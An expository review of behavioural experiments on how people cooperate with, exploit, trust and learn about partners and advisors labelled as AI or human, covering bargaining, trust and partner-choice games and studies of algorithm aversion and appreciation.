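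In the bargaining game, AI labels mainly changed who got the money and had little effect on the total. The averages that Godazgar and colleagues give for each label imply that earnings per player were £0.805 in all-human groups, about £0.81 with one AI label, about £0.80 with two, and £0.768 in all-AI groups. In mixed groups, then, most of what AI-labelled players lost went to the other players. Lost efficiency is therefore a poor description of what transparency did in bargaining, although in the prisoner's dilemma less cooperation usually reduces the pair's combined earnings.

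The gap was wider when two of the three players had a human label (£0.223) than when two had an AI label (£0.117). It did not clearly change over the ten rounds, but it may not persist in every setting. In one game where people chose their partners, an early bias against AI reversed.

One weakness of the study is that Godazgar and colleagues excluded 84 people who could not identify their opponents' labels after the game. Another is that they report dropouts without separating them by label, so the estimate could be biased if people treated as AI were more likely to quit. Doubts about the cover story are a smaller concern, because only 9.2% said they had doubted that the players shown as AI were AI systems.

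### Describing the AI as someone's delegate

Half of the groups in the bargaining experiment read that the AI players might be independent AI agents. The rest read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. Godazgar and colleagues expected people to be more generous in the second case, because treating the AI ungenerously would hurt a person. The gap was £0.160 with independent agents and £0.148 with delegates, and the estimated change was not statistically significant (p = .85).

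Because a non-significant result does not show that there is no difference, Godazgar and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. They had set that threshold at 0.2 standard deviations, or £0.071 per round. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the change had to fit between −£0.071 and +£0.071. It ran from −£0.072 to +£0.057, just past the lower limit, so the test did not establish equivalence (p = .051).

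The test result also depends on the choice of standard deviation. Measuring the spread across single rounds instead of across people's averages widens the threshold to £0.118, and the test then passes easily (p = .002). The interval is more informative, as it shows that calling the AI a delegate might have cut the penalty by 7 pence, almost half, or increased it by nearly 6 pence.

The experiment can't show why the delegate description had so little visible effect, but its wording may be part of the reason. Participants read only that others *might* have delegated, and during play the screen displayed "AI" in both conditions. The manipulation check asked about the labels, not about whom the AI represented. People may also have made low offers because they expected an AI to accept them, in which case it would not matter who received the money.

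Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, made the human stake real. Their 2,905 participants played five kinds of game in which ChatGPT could take over the decision of another participant, who still received the earnings. In some conditions chance decided whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the partner chose. Participants in these open conditions made one decision for the case of a human partner and another for the case of ChatGPT:

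| Decision | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sends money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picks the most common option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

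In the Stag Hunt, players earn the most by cooperating if their partner cooperates too, but defecting is the safe choice. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing.

Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions into an index of how much they benefit the players. The index was 0.69 for a human partner and 0.65 when the decision was randomly assigned to ChatGPT. When partners could choose whether to delegate, it was 0.71 for those who decided for themselves and 0.63 for those who delegated. Letting people tune ChatGPT to their own preferences beforehand did not change how others responded.

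Another group knew that the partner could have delegated to ChatGPT, but not whether the partner had done so. Their index was 0.71, so they behaved as if they were facing a human. This is surprising because they expected others to delegate fairly often, and people in fact delegated 41% of decisions. If they had treated the unknown partner as a mix of a human and ChatGPT in those proportions, the index would have been about 0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 = 0.68. Apparently, the possibility that a partner is an AI does not change people's behavior the way certainty does.

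The question format may have contributed to this result. People who decide for a human and for ChatGPT side by side may feel that their two answers should differ. Showing each person only one kind of partner would give a cleaner comparison because it would remove that pressure.

People seem to have anticipated the reaction, since they delegated 38% of decisions when the other player would know and 41% when the player would not. The reaction was partly misplaced, because the January 2023 version of ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt. It was a poor partner in other ways, returning little in the trust game and rarely picking the most commonly chosen planet.

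### Why people cooperate less

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect less cooperation from it. They might also be more willing to exploit it, care less about what it earns, or hold it to a different standard of fairness. The second player's choice in a trust game helps separate these explanations. The first player has already shown trust by then, so low expectations cannot explain a small return.

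In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which American participants played a game once, with either a human or an AI, and predicted what the other player would do. The AI cooperated as often as humans had in the same role. Participants read that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

| | Cooperated with human / AI | Expected cooperation from human / AI |
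|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% / 78% | 56% / 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% / 34% | 79% / 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% / 36% | 59% / 52% |
| Chicken | 69% / 56% | 67% / 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% / 80% | 78% / 79% |

Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Cooperation with the AI dropped significantly only in games where players could gain by defecting against a cooperative partner. Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but took advantage of the AI more often. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation.

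People don't seem to cooperate less with AI out of a wish to beat the machine. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator outscores the partner but gets 50 points instead of 100, and few people did this. In another game, which Karpus and colleagues designed to make the partner's kindness unmistakable, 43% of people returned the kindness of a human and 22% that of an AI. Those who exploited the AI also reported less guilt than those who exploited a human.

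The evidence against low expectations as an explanation is weaker than the evidence for exploitation. The prisoner's dilemma groups had only about 100 people each, so the 7-point difference in expected cooperation could reflect a true difference of around 20 points. In the Stag Hunt, where exploitation brings no gain, Karpus and colleagues found a 6-point drop that was not significant. Dvorak and colleagues found the same drop with nearly 2,000 people, and it was highly significant. Their participants also trusted ChatGPT less as first players and rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. They did worse at matching ChatGPT's choice of planet too, a task that offers nothing to exploit.

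So both explanations probably hold, and how much people expect of the AI may depend on how researchers describe it. People would likely expect different behavior from a system that supposedly reasons like a human than from a chatbot that half of the participants had already used. Low expectations also fit the results of the repeated prisoner's dilemma better than exploitation does. Participants who cooperated more with S++ earned more (r = 0.58), so exploiting it by defecting was not generally profitable. But participants may not have foreseen this, since Liefooghe and colleagues point out that people tend to expect algorithms to be consistent and so may not expect one to retaliate.

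Concern for the partner's earnings is harder to separate from willingness to exploit, because not caring what the machine earns is an obvious reason to exploit it. If that were the whole explanation, people would treat the AI like a human when a person receives its earnings. But participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment still returned less when ChatGPT had made the trusting move for another participant who would receive the money (2.35 against 2.55). They also said they cared less about equality in that case. This drop is much smaller than the fall from 75% to 34% in the American trust game, so a human beneficiary may well reduce exploitation, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. In a replication by Karpus and colleagues, people still exploited an AI that earned money for an institution.

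Another possible reason is that people see a machine's cooperation as programmed. A human who cooperates gives up a tempting gain and so seems to deserve something in return. This would explain why the decision-maker matters even when a person gets the money.

Different standards of fairness could explain the low opening offers in the bargaining game and the ultimatum game, but so could self-interest, because ChatGPT accepted less than humans did and proposers may have guessed this. The smallest offer people would accept is better evidence. If they thought fairness did not apply to machines, they should have accepted any positive amount from ChatGPT. Instead, they asked for slightly more from it than from a human, though the difference was only 0.05 points out of 10. They seem to have held ChatGPT to the usual standard while relaxing it for their own offers.

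The bargaining experiment gives only weak evidence that people exploit AI partners. In two-player deals, people kept 5.37 points with a partner labelled AI and 5.26 with one labelled human. The difference was not significant in a two-sided test (p = .089), though it would have been in one of the two one-sided tests that Godazgar and colleagues had planned.

People's willingness to exploit machines varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66% of second players in Japan cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI, compared with 75% and 34% in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese rates were nearly equal, at 41% and 42%.

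The data support the claim that algorithm exploitation is weaker in Japan, but not the researchers' conclusion that it is absent there. Across the cases in which players knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% of Japanese participants cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. That difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans who had done the same. Participants gave these ratings after the game, so the ratings can't show that expecting to feel guilty deterred anyone from exploiting the AI.

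## How people learn about a partner over repeated rounds

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the bargaining game, the bias against partners labelled as machines did not clearly fade with experience. In a third game, the bias reversed within ten rounds, and the label itself seems to have contributed. People who deal with both humans and AIs can learn what to expect from each only by attributing each outcome to the right kind of partner, which disclosure makes easy. When a partner's identity is concealed, people may think better of humans after a good experience with an AI, or expect less of AIs after a bad experience with a human.

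### Choosing between humans and bots

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 975 people, using a trust game in which the first player also chooses a partner. Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, half the candidates were people and half were bots running OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o.

At the start of each round, a selector had 10 points and met two randomly drawn candidates. The selector asked both the same question, often about how many points they would return, and read their replies. The selector then invested the 10 points in one candidate or kept them. The experimenters tripled any investment to 30 points, and the chosen candidate gave some of these back. Both candidates decided how much to return before they knew whom the selector had picked, and the selector guessed what each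 would return. At the end of the round, all three players saw one another's decisions, so selectors also learned how much the rejected candidate would have returned.

The players were anonymous and the pairings kept changing, so selectors could learn how humans or bots tended to behave, but not how any one candidate did.

In the first study, nobody learned which candidates were bots. A 10-point investment returned an average of 19.1 points from bots and 11.4 from humans, yet selectors chose bots and humans about equally often. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = .052).

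Selectors could have spotted the bots by the length of their messages, which averaged 120 characters, against 48 for the human candidates. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a selector who always picked the longer reply would have found the best-paying candidate in 76% of rounds. The actual selectors did so in 63%, even in the second half of the game. When asked at the end, 83% of participants in mixed groups thought that at least one player had been a bot, but so did 55% in groups without any. Suspecting that there are bots doesn't help people much if they can't tell which partners are bots.

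In the second study, the researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots. In half of the groups, icons also showed which candidates were human and which were bots. The third study repeated this design with 18 rounds instead of 10. These are the shares of rounds in which selectors made each choice, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| | Chose a human | Chose a bot | Kept the points |
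|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, identities hidden, all rounds | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Study 2, identities shown, first two rounds | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Study 2, identities shown, second half | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Study 3, identities hidden, second half | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

With the icons, selectors avoided bots at first and preferred them later. The preference was stronger than it appears from 0.54 against 0.39, because in many rounds selectors could not choose between a human and a bot. With five humans and five bots to draw from, both candidates are bots in 5/10 × 4/9 = 22% of rounds, and both are human in another 22%. Even a selector who chose a bot whenever possible would do so in only 78% of rounds. Still, selectors who knew which candidates were bots passed up many of them.

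In the first two rounds, selectors chose humans more often than bots even though they expected bots to return more (13.7 points, against 12.1 from humans), so low expectations don't explain the early avoidance. By the final round they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans, according to *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two studies. The paper also reports that when identities were hidden, selectors earned 3.9 points less per round than the best available choice would have brought, compared with 2.7 less when the icons showed identities. Disclosure thus removed about a third of the loss, even though the 2.7 figure includes the early rounds in which selectors avoided the bots.

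The human candidates did not become more generous in response to the competition. In the second study, when the icons were on, they returned less in later rounds, which made up for being chosen less often and kept their earnings steady over 10 rounds. Over 18 rounds, however, their earnings fell in the second half, whether or not selectors knew who was human.

In the third study, selectors again turned from humans to bots when they could see the icons. But with identities hidden, they also came to choose bots more often than humans (0.50 against 0.41), so some of them must have noticed the bots' style or that bots kept their promises more reliably. Disclosure improved selectors' earnings less than it had in the shorter game. A label may mainly help people learn sooner what they could partly work out for themselves given enough time.

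Jiang and colleagues also found that selectors who gave up on humans moved to bots when the icons were shown, but moved to keeping their points when they were not. Without the icons, selectors whose guesses about returns had been further off kept their points more often. Keeping the points was usually a mistake. In the hidden-identity groups of the second study, bots returned 18.9 points and humans 11.0, so even choosing candidates at random would have brought about 15 points instead of 10. Selectors in the third study still invested in about 91% of the later rounds, so concealment reduced investment somewhat but did not cause trust to collapse.

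### A rule for learning from outcomes

To explain these results, Jiang and colleagues used the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model in psychology of how people and animals learn from experience. After each outcome, the learner moves their expectation part of the way towards what happened:

new belief = old belief + rate × (outcome − old belief)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and the rate, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the learner reacts to it. At a rate of 0, the learner doesn't learn from experience, and at a rate of 1, only the latest outcome counts.

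Suppose a selector starts out expecting 13 points from anyone and learns at a rate of 0.2. A bot then returns 19 points, and after that a human returns 11. If the selector can't tell the two apart, there is only one belief to update. It first rises to 13 + 0.2 × (19 − 13) = 14.2 and then falls to 14.2 + 0.2 × (11 − 14.2) = 13.56. If the selector knows who is who, each outcome changes only the belief about that kind of partner:

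| | One shared belief | Belief about bots | Belief about humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| After a bot returns 19 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 13 |
| After a human returns 11 | 13.56 | 14.2 | 12.6 |

The gap grows as the game goes on. After five such outcomes of each kind, the two separate beliefs are about 17.0 for bots and 11.7 for humans, close to the true values of 19 and 11. If bots and humans keep alternating, the shared belief ends up alternating between about 14.6 and 15.4, about 4 points too low for bots and 4 too high for humans. More experience doesn't correct this, because each good outcome from a bot cancels a poor one from a human.

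Jiang and colleagues fitted a version of the model with four learning rates. Two measure how much a surprise from a human changes beliefs about humans and about bots, and the other two measure the same for a surprise from a bot. When identities were hidden, surprises from each kind of partner affected beliefs about the other. When the icons showed identities, surprises from humans hardly changed what selectors expected from bots. Surprises from bots still had some effect on beliefs about humans in the second study, but not in the third.

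The researchers also compared this four-rate model with a simpler one that allows only a single belief about all candidates. The four-rate model better predicted the guesses of groups left out of the fitting, but only when selectors could see who was a bot. The model assumes that selectors learned only from the candidate they had chosen, although the screen also showed the other candidate's decision.

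The raw guesses support the same conclusion without any model. In the first study, selectors initially expected human candidates to return 11.8 points, fairly close to the actual 12.9. By the last round they expected 13.7, but humans returned 9.7. Selectors expected more from humans even as humans became less generous, most likely because they credited humans with what the bots had done. Selectors in all-human groups did not make this error. Concealing an AI can therefore mislead people about other people, a harm that would not show up in an experiment with a single AI partner.

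A label is of little use if bots and humans behave alike, because keeping separate beliefs about them only spreads the evidence more thinly. At a learning rate of 0.2, ten outcomes reduce an initial error in a shared belief to 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of its size. If the outcomes are split evenly between two beliefs, each gets five, and 0.8⁵ = 33% of the initial error remains. The label would therefore make a mistaken first impression of AI partners last longer.

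A label also helps selectors only to the extent that the partners who share it behave alike. In this game, the bots' returns within a round had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, compared with 6.5 for the humans. The bots all ran the same model, with different names and personalities, and could not learn between rounds. If half of them had been generous and half stingy, the label "bot" would have grouped the two kinds together, much as concealment grouped bots with humans, and selectors would have needed to know which bot they were facing.

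### Learning whether an advisor is right

People can apply the learning rule only when they see an outcome. Selectors saw one every round, but people who ask for advice often find out much later whether it was right, or never. Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments using reasoning questions with two possible answers, such as whether a helium balloon in an accelerating car moves forwards or backwards.

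Participants first answered 30 questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an advisor by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, a helpful advisor always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer, so Jones and colleagues could measure how often people gave in to advisors with different records. Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in only some conditions.

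| Share who followed the advisor in the fifth conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure participants, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident participants, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident participants, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

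The advisor's record had a clear effect only when participants received feedback, whether they were unsure or confident. The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the difference, because it randomly assigned 420 participants to receive feedback or not, while the first two experiments took place at different times.

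In the third experiment, the last question was the one that the participant had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Among people with a helpful advisor, 67% of those who got feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Feedback taught people how far to trust the advisor, and that trust made them more vulnerable when a reliable advisor was wrong. Some deference was reasonable after the advisor had been right four times out of four, but learning how reliable an advisor is takes a different skill from learning to judge each piece of advice.

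People learned little about their advisors without feedback, even though they resisted some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, LLMs persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer that the participant had rejected, and 48% of the time when arguing for a false one. Participants in the second experiment also rated the helpful advisor as wrong less often than the unhelpful one. They seem to have rejected particular claims without holding them against the advisor. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

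The design also kept participants from judging the advisor by how often it agreed with them, a method that works for people who are usually right about a subject. Jones and colleagues picked the first four questions so that each participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, and the advisor agreed with exactly two of the four answers. Agreement therefore carried no information about the advisor's quality. A doctor who consults an AI on familiar cases could probably tell a very bad advisor from a good one without being told the correct answers, though this would not help with the unfamiliar cases for which the doctor most needs advice.

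Participants mostly followed LLM advisors from the first conversation, before the advisors had any record, and a run of correct answers then increased their trust only slightly. Feedback mainly reduced reliance on advisors that made mistakes, but only partly. In the first experiment, unsure participants who had just seen the advisor fail four times still followed it 61% of the time. They rated it as unreliable, but couldn't tell whether it was making honest errors or, as was the case, following instructions to mislead them.

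The fourth experiment compared an LLM (GPT-5) with human advisors, who were other participants arguing for answers the researchers had assigned them. All decision-makers got feedback. Across all five conversations, their final answers matched the advisor's 83% of the time with an LLM and 65% with a human, including conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, the gap was wider, at 83% with an LLM and 50% with a human.

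A helpful record increased people's reliance on LLMs but not on human advisors. In the last conversation, people followed the advice of LLMs with a helpful record 90% of the time and those with a mixed record 55% of the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The instructions mentioned only "an advisor" who might not always be correct, and most participants thought theirs was an AI, whether it was or not. The study therefore compared actual AI and human advisors, whose messages differed, rather than the effect of labeling an advisor as AI or human. It doesn't show that people trust AI advice more than human advice or learn about AI faster.

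Participants with human advisors followed the advice at similar rates whether they believed the advisor was a human (51%) or an AI (47%). They reported these beliefs after the last conversation, so the comparison has the usual problems of sorting people by belief. Still, one would expect a larger gap if the LLMs' advantage came merely from people believing they were talking to an AI.

The quality of the explanations is a more likely reason. Human advisors often had to defend answers they did not understand. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. A participant who learned that such an advisor had been right might well have thought it was luck. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may see machines as more consistent and so expect a machine's record to continue.

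One part of the third experiment used an AI label. Instead of a conversation, some participants got a one-line hint under the heading "The LLM Assistant says", which named an answer without giving reasons. In the last round, they followed the hint only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for advice given in conversation. The missing reasons could explain this gap just as well as the label. Participants who got feedback followed hints 25% of the time after four right ones and 6% after four wrong ones. So people can learn about an openly labelled AI from its results alone if they are shown those results.

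### Why the bias reversed in one game and persisted in others

People saw some results in all three of the repeated games with labels, yet the bias reversed in only one of them.

| | Partner selection | Prisoner's dilemma | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | What each candidate would return | The partner's moves | Proposals and the final split |
| Choice of partner | New candidates every round | None | Whom to include, from the same two opponents |
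| Real difference between partners | Bots returned 19 points, humans 11 | Small | None |
| Bias against the AI label | Reversed within 10 rounds | Persisted over 50 rounds | No clear change over 10 rounds |

The feedback in the partner-selection game was unusually reliable because a selector who distrusted bots could not make them less generous by avoiding them. Candidates decided how much to return without knowing whether the selector had chosen them, and the bots had no memory of earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran, by contrast, early distrust could make the bot less cooperative and so seem justified.

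Something similar may have happened in the bargaining game. Players who made a low offer to an opponent labelled as AI often got a deal, because the opponent was actually a human who was under time pressure like everyone else and didn't know why the offer was low. These players could reasonably conclude that low offers to AI players work. Godazgar and colleagues found no systematic change in the gap between first offers over the ten rounds (p = .380), which fits this account but doesn't establish it.

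Having a choice of partner matters because it lets people compare. Selectors often had a human and a bot side by side, and they saw both returns whichever one they chose. This helped them avoid a common problem in learning from experience, where people avoid an option they expect to dislike and so never discover that they were wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, each participant had one partner throughout, so those who played a labelled bot couldn't see how a human would have treated them. But choice isn't enough by itself, because players in the bargaining game could also choose whom to make a deal with, and the bias persisted.

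The size of the real difference between partners is probably the most important factor. Selectors in the partner-selection game avoided bots at first even though they expected slightly more points from them, which looks more like a preference for dealing with humans than a mistaken belief about bots. Learning doesn't necessarily remove such a preference, but it can reveal an advantage large enough to outweigh it. If dealing with a human is worth 3 points to a selector, the selector picks the human at the start, when bots seem to offer an extra 13.7 − 12.1 = 1.6 points. By the final round the expected advantage is 18.2 − 13.4 = 4.8 points, so the selector picks the bot. The advantage of a bot partner was much smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, and there was none in the bargaining game because every player was human. The same preference could therefore have lasted in both games, however well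 people learned.

Selectors may instead have played safe in their early choices because they felt less sure about bots than about humans, even though they expected bots to return slightly more. If so, experience would remove the bias itself, because selectors become less uncertain with every return they see. The three games differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations. A good test would be a version of the partner-selection game in which labelled bots return exactly as much as humans. Caution about an unfamiliar partner should fade over the rounds, while a preference for humans should persist.

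## How much weight people give to estimates and forecasts labelled human or AI

Numbers are the easiest kind of advice to keep identical while changing only whether the source is labelled human or AI. An estimate of 163 pounds looks the same whether a person or a computer produced it, whereas a chatbot's long messages can reveal that it is an AI, and a live partner in a game reacts to how people treat it. Two papers shaped research on how people use such numbers, and their titles name opposite findings, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be right because the papers tested different things.

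### Seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people act as admissions officers for a business school. For each applicant, participants saw facts such as test scores and interview quality, then predicted how successful the student would be, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built from past students' records also predicted each applicant's percentile.

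In the first stage, participants were randomly assigned to see the results of their own forecasts for 15 applicants, the model's, both, or neither. In the second, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the actual result.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. The model was the better bet in all five studies. In the first, it would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Across the studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model beat the human. Even they chose the model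 less often than people who had not seen its results, although the difference was not significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

Participants also rated their confidence in both forecasters from 1 to 5. These are the averages from the first study and from the largest one, in which 1,036 people ranked states:

| | Saw neither | Saw own results | Saw model's results | Saw both |
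|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Students: confidence in oneself | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| States: confidence in the model | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| States: confidence in oneself | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not clearly lower their confidence in themselves.

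Some of the lost confidence in the model was reasonable. If students' percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 for every applicant gives an average error of 25. The model's average error was about 22 and the participants' was about 27. So people who decided that the model was not much good at predicting students were right, but they were wrong to keep thinking they were any better. In the task with the states, always guessing the middle rank would give an average error of 12.5 ranks, while the model's was only 4.3 and the participants' was 8.3. Seeing the model's results reduced confidence in it less in this task, but people still became less willing to bet on a forecaster that made about half as much error as they did.

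This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an identity label, because the model and the human made different forecasts. It also provides little evidence about how people treat an algorithm they have no experience with. Participants who had not seen the model's results either preferred the model to the human or were about equally willing to choose each. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that other researchers nevertheless often cite the experiment as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

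### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues used the judge–advisor procedure and measured the weight of advice. They generated the advice by averaging many people's estimates. Averaging is a very simple algorithm, so in the early experiments they could truthfully attribute the advice to either a group of people or an algorithm.

In the first experiment, for example, everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the figure of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164). One group read that this was the average estimate of earlier participants, and the other that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. The mean weights of advice in this and four similar comparisons were:

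| Task | Human label | Algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next week's chart position of ten songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one stranger would like another as a date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with "another participant" as the human advisor | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A visual estimate, with the number of people behind the advice stated | 0.24 | 0.34 |

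The algorithm label raised the weight people gave to advice by 10 to 16 percentage points, a large effect for a change of a few words. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the difference in weight between advisors described as poor and those described as excellent was 16 points.

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it about 12 points less. Companies have also assumed that people give more weight to human advice. Logg and colleagues cite Stitch Fix, a clothing service that picks clothes with a mix of algorithms and human judgement and puts a personal note from a stylist in every box to draw attention to the human part. If customers react to clothes as participants reacted to songs and dates,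 playing down the algorithm could make them value the selection less, but taste in one's own clothes may well be different.

In the last comparison in the table, the researchers told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. If everyone's guesses are about equally good and their errors are independent, the best answer is a plain average of all the guesses, including the participant's own. That means giving the single person's advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 314/315, or practically 1. Participants gave the person 0.24, which is 0.26 too little, and the algorithm 0.34, which is 0.66 too little. So people can show "appreciation", by giving an algorithm more weight than a person, and still have a strong bias against it compared with the weights that would have made them most accurate.

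People's trust in an algorithm may also depend on what they think the word means. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. People who think of an algorithm this way will naturally trust it with a number. The label "AI" may instead bring to mind an LLM, a different sort of advisor that chats, apologises and occasionally makes things up.

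### After a bad forecast

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) reports a label experiment that included a piece of bad advice. It found no general preference for human over automated forecasting advice, but after the bad advice, people reduced their use of the automated advisor significantly more than their use of the human one. This fits the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues and the reasoning-question experiments by Jones and colleagues, where a mixed record reduced reliance on LLM advisors far more than on human ones.

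In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had participants manage flood defences and forecast a river's water level over ten rounds. Participants lost money for every centimetre they were off. In each round they made a forecast, saw the advisor's, revised their own and then learned the true level. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from a human expert, but both groups saw the same numbers. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money. The other nine were good.

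Reliance on the algorithm did not fall more than reliance on the expert after the bad forecast. From the second round to the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight on the expert's. If this is right, people who keep using an algorithm go back to relying on it after a mistake faster than they go back to relying on a human.

I would not lean on either number very hard, a cautious reader might say, and the statistics bear that out.

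The study had 87 usable participants. The 95% confidence interval for the immediate reaction runs from a fall about 0.33 larger for the algorithm to one about 0.18 larger for the expert, so there could easily have been a sizeable extra penalty for the algorithm, like the one Prahl and Van Swol found. The interval for the recovery runs from about 0.01 to 0.62. Leffrang and colleagues also based the recovery estimate on only two of the ten rounds, and single rounds are noisy.

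The format probably matters as well. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants make a single choice that applied to all the remaining forecasts, so a temporary loss of confidence had a lasting effect. Participants in the flood task could give the algorithm a little weight, see that it had been right, and give it more next time.

### Responding to advice, then moving

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, propose that people take advice in two steps. They first decide whether to use it, and if they do, they decide how far to move. The mean weight is then roughly:

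mean weight = share who respond × average weight among those who respond

To find out which step a label affects, the researchers gave 436 people one of four 32-question tasks. Participants judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two cities a photo showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person described in census data earned at least $50,000. They answered on a slider between the two options, saw advice on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, sometimes shifted at random. The researchers told everyone that the advisor was 80% accurate and varied only whether they called it human or AI. They counted a participant as responding to the advice if the participant moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length.

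| Task | Which most people thought would do better | Responded, human label | Responded, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI (67%) | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | AI (65%) | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income | AI (67%) | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm | Humans (79%) | 39.8% | 34.0% |

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that labelling advice as AI made people more likely to respond to it in the three tasks where most of them expected an AI to do better, and less likely in the fourth. Among people who responded, the label made no significant difference to how much they changed their answers.

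These effects are much smaller than the ones Logg and colleagues found. If people who respond to the advice move 60% of the way towards it, the mean weight for the paintings is 0.523 × 0.6 = 0.31 with the AI label and 0.460 × 0.6 = 0.28 with the human one, a gap of 3 or 4 points instead of 10 to 16. One likely reason is that participants already knew the advisor was 80% accurate, so they learned less from the label. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differ, but it would be easy to test by showing all participants the label and only half of them the accuracy figure.

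The second step, how far people move, is also harder to study than the first because it includes only people who chose to respond. If an AI label persuades a few more half-convinced people to respond, they will probably move less than the rest and lower the group's average. This could hide a real effect of the label on how far people move.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More than Their Peers*, used a statistical correction for this kind of selection and got a different answer. In their data, the source of the advice and people's beliefs about it affected both whether people responded and how far they moved toward the advice. A larger gap between the advice and a person's first answer made people more likely to respond, but those who responded moved a smaller share of the way. That might explain why earlier studies disagree about whether people discount distant advice.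 For example, if 30% of people respond to nearby advice and move 80% of the way, the mean weight is 0.24. If 60% respond to distant advice and move 40% of the way, the mean weight is also 0.24. Slightly different percentages could make the mean weight higher for either nearby or distant advice.

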